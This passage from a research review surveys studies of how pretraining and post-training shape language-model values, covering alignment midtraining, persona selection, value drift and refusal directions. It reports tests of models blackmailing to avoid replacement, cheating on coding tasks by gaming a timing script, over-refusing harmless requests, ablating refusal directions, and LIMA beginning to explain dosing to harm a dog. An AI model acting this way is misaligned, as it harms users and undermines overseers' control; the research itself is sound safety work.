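OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) addresses that possibility. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. They trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of the misaligned documents, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training,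 which could have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences between the three models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had.

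The differences mostly faded on seven chat tests, which included compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models and deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic. The model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven. The first did better on a test of whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every test. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AI in them acted.

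In agent tests, such as coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail rose during this training, even though none of it was about safety.

### Explaining the disagreement

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. On the questions they share, late exposure to the documents moved both sets of models in the same direction. Tice and colleagues ran no realistic chat or agent tests, partly because their models were too weak to work as agents, so OpenAI's result mainly limits how far their finding extends. But OpenAI's effect was smaller even on the shared questions, which several features of the design could explain.

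A ceiling effect may explain part of this, since OpenAI's models already chose the aligned action so often that the documents had little room to improve them. The amount of text is a less likely explanation. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion when they spread the documents throughout training, but needed only 500 million when they added them late.

Timing could matter more on unfamiliar tests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, guided by a written constitution of values. To compare early and late exposure, they included the reflections throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining for one 3-billion-parameter model, and gave another the same reflections only in the final stage.

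The researchers gave both models the same SFT, then tested them on moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. The early model preferred the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one, which did no better than a model with no reflections. The early model also followed the constitution more closely. But the late model was at least as good at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the early model's advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points.

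OpenAI's late documents may therefore have changed answers to familiar questions without changing the model's values more broadly. The comparison is inexact because Minder and colleagues' reflections are in the assistant's own voice, while OpenAI's documents describe fictional AIs. Minder and colleagues also measured which option a model assigned a higher probability, not what it did in conversation, and they used no reinforcement learning.

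The advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the SFT responses had the same style and values as the earlier reflections. It disappeared when the researchers used the original responses to the same prompts. They call the link between the assistant and the pretrained character "persona binding". OpenAI's training in mathematics and coding included nothing designed to create such a link, which may be another reason the documents had so little effect.

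### When later training points the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily post-training can override the effects of earlier training text, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter that shares out work by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice.

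When the policies conflicted, the 110-billion-parameter model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the one trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The same fine-tuning produced opposite behavior because its examples fit either motive, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favored the other policy, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. In ordinary conversation, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so talking to it would not have revealed the change.

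Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence, even when every example was ambiguous. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised the rate of charter choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. This fits OpenAI's results, in which reasoning training came after the documents.

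Baines and colleagues studied mainly one artificial task, usually with a single run per condition. Real post-training data has many examples that bear directly on honesty and harm, so it may leave much less open to interpretation than the ambiguous examples did. But a value that appears in billions of web pages might be harder to override than a made-up shipping rule.

Some late interventions have worked better. Baines and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study in which documents about Claude's constitution improved behavior on unfamiliar agent tests. The improvement could last through reinforcement learning. They also cite Cho and colleagues (2026), who found that similar documents helped, but less so when models had to resist active pressure. Text that explains principles may generalize better than stories in which an AI makes one good choice, but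 nobody has compared the two under OpenAI's conditions.

### Toxic data and later correction

Work on toxic language gives better support to the idea that early exposure to bad behavior can make that behavior easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice.

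Li and colleagues expected the toxic posts to help because a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. A concept that is rare in the data may share a direction with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it disturbs them too, while a common concept gets a more distinct direction. They first demonstrated this in a tiny artificial network. They then tested how well simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the language models' internal activations. The classifiers were slightly but reliably more accurate on the model trained with 25% toxic data than on the one trained only on clean data.

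The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how toxic the models' continuations are when the prompts are about demographic groups. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it generates text.

| Correction | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
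| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model with toxic data started out worse but finished better under every method. The difference was tiny after SFT and large after DPO, although the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had very little effect. Beyond 10% toxic data, the benefit under steering began to shrink.

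This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the formula for the optimal policy, which implies that, with the same rewards and the same β, a reference model that favors toxic responses more should produce a trained model that favors them more. But the formula treats each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. A real model trains on one set of prompts and has to generalize to others, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining affects how well it does so. A base model's behavior before post-training may therefore be a poor predictor of its behavior afterwards.

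4chan posts also have an unusual style, so the model may have learned to recognize forum talk as much as toxicity. A distinctive style could be easier to move away from than toxicity spread through ordinary writing. Another reason for caution is that Tice and colleagues' models that were given misaligned documents late in training were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training.

### Filtering, rewriting and labeling

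Developers usually remove harmful text from pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues introduced SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They filtered its web data, but also rewrote unsafe documents as safer narratives, added examples of refusals and moral education, and tagged harmful content with a special marker.

Minder and colleagues compared SafeLM with their own models of the same size. SafeLM resisted jailbreaks better, but it also refused 33% of harmless requests, while their models refused between 14% and 17%. When they gave SafeLM's base model their own post-training, it refused 17% of harmless requests, and jailbreaks succeeded more often. Much of SafeLM's caution therefore seems to have come from its post-training, even though its makers designed the pretraining data for safety. SafeLM also trained on ten times as many tokens as the other models, so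 we can't credit its better resistance to jailbreaks to the design of its data alone.

Another weakness of removing harmful text is that a model can work backwards to harmful answers from the facts that remain. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on statements about which drugs cause which outcomes in a fictional medical world. Asking what a drug does counted as safe, but asking which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers removed every statement that answered the harmful kind of question, yet the model still gave a harmful answer 31% of the time when an attacker supplied the first words of the response. Removing all mention of dangerous outcomes nearly eliminated these answers but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

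Their alternative, Safety Reflection Pretraining, keeps more of the text and labels it. A small classifier marks each passage of up to about 100 words as "safe" or "unsafe", and the label becomes part of the training text. A signal to stop writing follows each "unsafe" label. The model learns from this to check its own output as it writes. In the medical world, this method cut harmful answers under the same attack to 8% and kept accuracy on safe questions at 75%.

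Li, Tang and colleagues also trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of real web text and compared adding the verdicts in both pretraining and SFT with adding them in SFT alone. Models trained on the verdicts in both stages recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for SFT alone, but raised slightly more false alarms. They also no longer checked less often under attack.

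Among models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, those that saw the verdicts only in SFT improved quickly with size at recognizing unsafe text. Pretraining may therefore matter less for this skill in large models. Minder and colleagues found the opposite trend for values: the benefit of early exposure grew with scale. But they compared only two sizes, and they also trained the larger model on more text. Neither team tested a model close to the size of current commercial ones.

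### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, pretraining text could shape the Assistant's character by determining which characters are available to select. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data, much as Tice and colleagues did.

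They support the hypothesis with evidence from how models behave, how training generalizes, and how models work internally. For example, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the same work, mentions that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A developer is unlikely to train a model to say this, but a human character would naturally say it. Minder and colleagues point to studies that matched personality traits to particular directions in a model's activations. These directions appear early in training and persist, and researchers can use them to change the model's behavior.

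Some of the pretraining experiments also fit. Minder and colleagues removed from the SFT data every example that cited a particular article of their constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article in conversation, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. The assistant had evidently learned something from the pretrained character that post-training hadn't taught it. Tice and colleagues wrote stories about a virtuous entity with an invented name. A model trained on them chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model when told that it was that entity.

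Other results fit less well with the hypothesis that an assistant draws on the AI characters in its training text. If it does, OpenAI's misaligned documents should have done more harm than its aligned ones, but they didn't on most of the chat and agent tests. Baines and colleagues' model kept endorsing the charter after it had mostly stopped following it, which is odd for a single consistent character. The hypothesis could explain these results if post-training selected a different character in each case, but unless it predicts which character post-training will select, it can be made to fit almost any result.

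Minder and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their results, that post-training can't install values the model didn't learn in pretraining. Baines and colleagues' experiment suggests that it can at least install rules of conduct. Models that had never seen the charter learned to follow the rules in their fine-tuning examples as reliably as models that had trained on 190 million tokens of documents about it. The documents helped only with the two rules that the examples left out, where they raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%.

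## Comparing the same model before, during and after post-training

Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning to teach models rules that were absent from pretraining. To find out whether ordinary post-training does something similar, researchers give the same test to a base model, intermediate checkpoints, and the finished assistant.

Comparing the same model before, during and after post-training shows how far training moved it, but not how much its final behavior still depends on the base model. Suppose one base model gives some answer with log odds of −2 and another with log odds of 0, and the same post-training adds 3 to both. They finish at 1 and 3. Post-training has reversed the first model's answer, but the two models are still 2 apart. A researcher who followed only one of them could not detect that remaining difference.

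### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that four base models expressed as they went through post-training. The models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The test had 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o rated how likely each response was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 responses and agreed with 92% of the ratings.

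The researchers ran SFT on two datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains short tasks and answers written by another OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's responses by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points. Qwen3 4B also became more neutral with WildChat and more supportive with Alpaca.

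The datasets differ in the same way. GPT-4o classed 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive. Nobody designed either dataset to teach opinions about immigration. In a sample of WildChat's neutral conversations, 62% were refusals, and the rest discussed the topic in a balanced way. Much of what the models learned from WildChat was therefore probably GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take a side.

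Some of the early movement may reflect the form of the responses. The researchers added "Response:" to each question to get answers from the base models. The first steps of SFT teach a model to answer at all, which could change GPT-4o's ratings even if the model's leanings stayed the same. Comparing the datasets avoids this problem, because both runs started from the same base model. Regardless of how neutral Llama 3 3B was at the start, WildChat raised its neutral share by 0.37 more than Alpaca did.

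Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model influenced cognitive biases more than the SFT data did. The two results are compatible if SFT most strongly influences behavior that its examples demonstrate directly. WildChat contains many refusals to take a side on political questions, but few SFT examples show how to respond to an irrelevant number in a budgeting problem.

### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the SFT checkpoints on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. They conclude that preference training on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". The table shows the changes they measured in the supportive and neutral shares for UltraFeedback.

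| Topic | PPO: support | PPO: neutral | DPO: support | DPO: neutral | SimPO: support | SimPO: neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.18 | −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | −0.18 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.24 |

Some of these changes were more than "minimal". SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, and it raised support for immigration by more than SFT on Alpaca had. Preference training did shift stances less than SFT on WildChat, but that SFT stage also involved more training. WildChat has about four times as many examples as UltraFeedback, and SFT used 40 times the learning rate of PPO and SimPO.

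The neutral share fell in all nine cases. UltraFeedback favors helpful answers, so training on it may have removed some of the models' refusals. That would make the models look more opinionated without teaching them any particular opinion.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to a low "value gap" in the preference data. They rated the stance of the preferred and rejected responses in each pair and found that most pairs barely differed in stance and differed more in style, such as tone and length. If two responses differ only in stance and raters like them equally, the reward difference between them is zero. Under the formula for the optimal policy, their relative odds then stay the same as in the reference model for any value of β.

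To test this explanation, the researchers made preference data with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two standard datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one response supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supportive response was always preferred, and in the other, the opposing response was. The table shows how much each method raised the share of the preferred stance in Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

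| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

A rise of 0.90 in this share means that the model opposed abortion in at most a tenth of its responses before DPO and at least nine-tenths afterwards. Preference training can evidently override the stances that SFT established when the preferred and rejected responses differ on them.

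Bhatia and colleagues interpret the DPO results differently, arguing that DPO amplifies stances the SFT checkpoint already favors but moves the model only partway toward stances the checkpoint disfavors. The immigration results fit this weakly, but on abortion and climate action the shift toward opposition was larger than the shift toward support.

The paper also attributes the differences between the methods to features of the training objectives, such as PPO's KL penalty and the fixed margin at which SimPO's signal weakens. But the differences may instead come from the learning rate, which was 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two. PPO's apparent caution also depends on the starting checkpoint. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by as much as 0.54, with the largest increase on economic and social policy. That figure may be wrong, however, because the paper prints identical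 shifts for the Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

In the researchers' tests, a smaller β allowed larger shifts with PPO, as theory predicts. With DPO, they report that a smaller β kept the model closer to its SFT checkpoint, which is the opposite of what the formula implies and of what Liu and colleagues found.

### SFT and safety in Gemini

Bhatia and colleagues used small models and public datasets. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in two much larger commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Its interpretability team ran SFT on the pretrained-only versions using the usual Gemini data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages.

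The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on safety tests that measured how often a model made the wrong decision in an ethical dilemma, complied with harmful requests, refused harmless ones, or cheated on a programming task by gaming the task's timing script. The team also looked for unwanted behavior in responses to 50,000 real user prompts. The team had expected the later stages to matter more, and it warns that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

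The experiment separates the effect of SFT from that of later training, but not from that of pretraining, so the team credits pretraining and SFT together. Because the team gives no scores for the base models, the similar results could mean either that SFT set the behavior or that it brought out behavior the base models already had.

In a follow-up, Google DeepMind tried to remove unwanted traits by deleting the SFT examples that display them. This often worked surprisingly poorly. The traits it examined included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. A trait can therefore first appear after SFT without coming from the examples that most obviously show it. It might come from subtler patterns in the remaining examples, or from pretraining.

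### Geopolitical choices

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven pairs of base and chat models, each pair from a different developer, to find out when models start to favor particular countries. Its main evidence is the base models' own scores.

In a typical scenario, one country shoots down another's military aircraft after it crosses the border, and the two disagree about whether the crossing was deliberate. The model chooses which country, A or B, acted more justifiably. The researchers filled the scenarios with 28 pairs of countries and ran each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one letter. They also asked which country acted less justifiably. A model that really favors China should choose it for the first question but not the second, so they kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which answers usually flipped this way.

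A model's preference here is the log odds of the answer that favors China, averaged over scenarios and opponents, with zero being neutral. The table gives the English-language results for the four Chinese developers.

| Model | Developer | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

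Qwen went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favor. It was the only model to end up clearly favoring China. The three Western models (Llama 3, Gemma 4 and Mistral) all shifted against China by 0.72 to 2.04.

All the models but Yi, six of the seven, therefore moved in the direction one might expect from where their developers are based. This is weak evidence of a general rule. If the direction of each shift were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032, but seven models are few for such a test.

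Two of the six supporting cases also have questionable starting points. The GLM base model was already far from neutral, and its preferences varied much more from country to country than those of any other base model. Post-training reduced this variation but increased it in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the release labeled "base" had already been trained on some instruction data. They exclude it from their claim that base models are near neutral but count it among the six. Mistral's base model gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.04%. Without these two families, four of five shifts fit the pattern, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time.

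Qwen's result is much stronger than the general pattern, and it persisted in several checks. Rewording the question didn't change the direction of the preference, and an instruction to answer as neutrally as possible weakened it by about half. The preference also appeared with invented countries, where Qwen favored "Zhaodong" most and "Bretherland" least, so it doesn't depend entirely on learned facts about China.

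The preference had much less effect on Qwen's written choices. When asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before its answer, Qwen chose China about as often as the other country. It tended to pick whichever country was labeled B and then justify that choice. The probabilities of the two letters still favored China, but the preference had fallen from 2.91 to 0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1. The test may therefore exaggerate how biased Qwen would seem to a user.

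Bladon and Bent can't tell which part of post-training caused the shift, because the developers don't publish enough detail. They also can't tell whether Alibaba intended it, since training for helpfulness or caution could have changed the model's attitude to countries as a side effect.

### The elicitation problem

Qwen's base model may have been neutral about China, or it may have had a preference that the test failed to bring out. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out the second possibility for base models in general. This elicitation problem arises because a base model's score depends on both its leanings and whether the prompt gets it to express them.

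A base model learned from text in which almost anything could follow an exam question about two countries, including an answer key in random order. If it assigns each answer letter about the same probability, it will score near zero regardless of its associations with China. Chat models have learned to treat the question as addressed to them, so post-training could shift the score substantially by teaching a model to apply a preference it already had.

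The problem is most obvious when a base model doesn't answer at all, as with Mistral. Qwen's base model did answer, giving A and B a combined probability of 99.8%. Differences in the prompt don't explain its shift either. The chat models' prompts included a sentence saying that both sides had valid perspectives, and the base models' prompts didn't. Qwen's shift stayed between 3.2 and 3.35 whether the researchers removed the sentence from the chat prompt or added it to the base prompt. However, a model can choose a letter every time without connecting it to the scenario. A useful control would be to ask the base model factual questions in the same format, such as which of two countries first crossed the border.

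Giving a base model and a chat model the same prompt doesn't make the comparison completely fair, because the format will be unfamiliar to one of them. Plain text suits base models, while chat models are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation. Researchers can address this by testing both models in both formats, or by choosing a task on which the base model does better, since a failure to elicit its abilities couldn't explain that result.

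### Predicting what people do

Predicting human behavior is such a task. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to say whether each is a real word. A language model reads the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response.

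The researchers scored models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families by the negative logarithm of the probability each model assigned to what the participant did, so lower scores mean better predictions. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained versions did.

The differences were small. Binz and colleagues report them as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. The average d was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Across successive generations of Qwen, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

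One possible explanation is that post-trained models are less random. Suppose people choose the left-hand option 70% of the time. A base model that gives it a probability of 70% has an average score of 0.61. If post-training raises that probability to 99%, the score worsens to 1.39, because the model gives a probability of only 1% to the option people choose the other 30% of the time. Its best guess is still "left", which is right as often as before. The formula for the optimal policy predicts this kind of sharpening when β is small and both the reference model and the reward favor the same response.

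Binz and colleagues tested whether post-training had only sharpened the probabilities by counting how often each model's most probable response matched the participant's choice. If it had, the base and post-trained models would have been equally accurate. The post-trained models were less accurate, so post-training must also have changed which response was most probable. Sharpening may still account for part of the gap.

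The prompt format doesn't explain the gap. The main results used plain-text prompts for all models, and adding the markers that chat models expect made those models' predictions worse.

A larger set of comparisons found that the direction of the effect depends on the task. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, including bargaining games where two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. The paper compared the probability each model gave to a choice, such as accepting an offer, with what the person did. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22.

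Testing the models in both formats addressed the elicitation problem. Base models won about five times as often as post-trained models, whether both received plain text or the post-trained model's chat format, which the base models had never trained on. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the post-trained ones catch up either, so they weren't merely reporting what they would do themselves.

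These results cover only prompts that base models could handle. Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on the possible choices, and pairs in which both models predicted people poorly. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons. When they asked for decisions in ordinary language instead of a structured data format, the base models rarely produced a valid choice.

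The results reversed for simpler decisions. Post-trained models won about four times as often in games with a single round and about twice as often in choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models expect people to behave as they ideally should. This works well when people do roughly what game theory recommends, as they often did in the one-round games, but badly once players start to punish, reward or mistrust each other because of earlier rounds.

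Binz and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training made predictions worse in every area of psychology they examined. Here too, the difference may arise because their transcripts include a participant's earlier responses, so a model can improve its predictions by picking up that person's habits. Their measure also penalizes overconfidence more than a correlation does.

Post-training can improve a model's ability to predict people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier version of the dataset. It predicted behavior in new experiments better than its base model did, with an average d of 0.28. The effect of post-training therefore depends on what developers train for, and they train assistants to give good answers rather than typical ones.

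### Directions inside the network

Behavior can't always show whether a base model lacks a trait or just doesn't express it, so researchers can also compare the models' internal activity. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some concepts correspond to a direction in that space. Moving a point along that direction makes the model treat the text as more true, for example, or more harmful.

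Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such directions in base and post-trained models. To find the one for truthfulness, they gave a model simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded its activity *h* at the last token of each. The direction is the difference between two averages:

$$t=\text{mean of }h\text{ over true statements}\;-\;\text{mean of }h\text{ over false statements}$$

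If post-training keeps a model's representation of truth, a direction found in the base model should also work in the post-trained model. Du and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. They first used the direction to classify new statements as true or false from the Instruct model's activations. On statements about cities, the Instruct model's own direction was right 95% of the time and the base model's 96%. Across six sets of statements, swapping directions changed accuracy by less than four percentage points.

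They then used the directions to change the model's answers, which is stronger evidence because a direction could correlate with truth without affecting what the model outputs. Adding the direction to the activity for a false statement makes the model label the statement true, and subtracting it from the activity for a true statement makes the model label that statement false. The base model's direction changed the Instruct model's answers as effectively as the Instruct model's own direction did. Results for Mistral 7B were similar.

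Refusal worked differently, although Du and colleagues found its direction in the same way, by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Removing the direction from a model's activations should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused after each change. The SFT model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI.

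| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. In Llama, post-training therefore seems to have produced refusal largely by means other than strengthening the base model's existing tendency to refuse. Behavior alone couldn't have shown this, because the base model already refused 21% of harmful requests. Gemma 2 9B gave similar results.

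The pattern has exceptions. Adding the base model's direction to Llama's SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the 59% in the base model itself. In a very small Qwen model, removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction did. Du and colleagues' description of this kind of transfer as unsuccessful fits Llama and Gemma better than Qwen.

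The elicitation problem also affects comparisons of the models' internals, since the researchers needed different prompt templates for base and chat models. For Llama, they also took the refusal directions from different positions in the prompt, which could make the directions look less alike. But they used the same position for both Gemma models, and the base model's direction still had little effect on the chat model.

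A shared direction for truthfulness means that the two models distinguish true from false statements in a similar way. They may still differ in honesty, because post-training could change what a model does with that distinction. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern for confidence. They examined neurons known to adjust how certain a model is, and at least eight of the top ten were the same before and after post-training. Since base and post-trained models still differ in confidence, something else must have changed.

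The base model may also have influenced the refusal results. Meta and the Allen Institute post-trained Llama 3.1 8B separately, yet the refusal direction from one model worked fairly well in the other. Similar training data could explain this, but so could the shared base model, if it determined where in the network refusal developed. Separating these explanations would require applying the same post-training to several base models. Even then, the directions would be hard to compare because separately pretrained models don't share a coordinate system.

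## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its tests

Du and colleagues found that Llama's post-training left its representation of truth almost unchanged but largely built its refusals anew. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which fits the first result better than the second. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. A base model might continue a question as a quiz, a forum thread or a textbook passage. On this view, post-training mainly teaches it to continue as an assistant would.

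To conclude that the base model determines most of an assistant's behavior, we need evidence that post-training adds little and a reason to think that a small addition can't have a large effect. Nearly all the research has been about how much post-training adds.

### A thousand examples

If alignment mostly teaches a format, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, with no preference training. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote most of the other 250 themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant.

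Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts, choosing the better of two responses or calling a tie. LIMA won or tied 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The comparison used the versions available in April 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

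The comparisons with commercial products also involve different base models, so they can't isolate what post-training contributed. A better test compares LIMA with a second copy of its base model, LLaMA 65B, which Zhou and colleagues trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. Crowd workers preferred LIMA, even though it was trained on only 1,000 examples, which were chosen more carefully. Training a smaller LLaMA model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of its responses. But adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

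The LIMA study measured how much people liked single responses to fairly ordinary requests. It provides little evidence about mathematics or safety. Thirteen of the training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, the model suggested Benadryl and began to explain the dosage.

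### Few parameters

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) sorts the support for the hypothesis into three kinds. Some studies, like LIMA, show that a few examples are enough to align a base model. Others show that training needs to change only a few parameters. A third group shows that a base model can behave like an assistant with no change to its weights.

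The evidence on parameters comes largely from methods such as LoRA, whose added weights usually number less than 1% of the model's. Researchers have also compressed the whole difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter, with little loss of performance.

The changes also seem to be concentrated near the network's output, which would make them superficial in an almost literal sense. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with their SFT versions. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' internal representations stayed above 0.98 (out of 1) through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the end. But the layers that changed most weren't the most useful to train. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned only the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter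 model, it solved 37.5% of a set of math problems, compared with 28% when they applied LoRA to every layer.

### Comparing token choices

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of alignment token by token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's chosen token.

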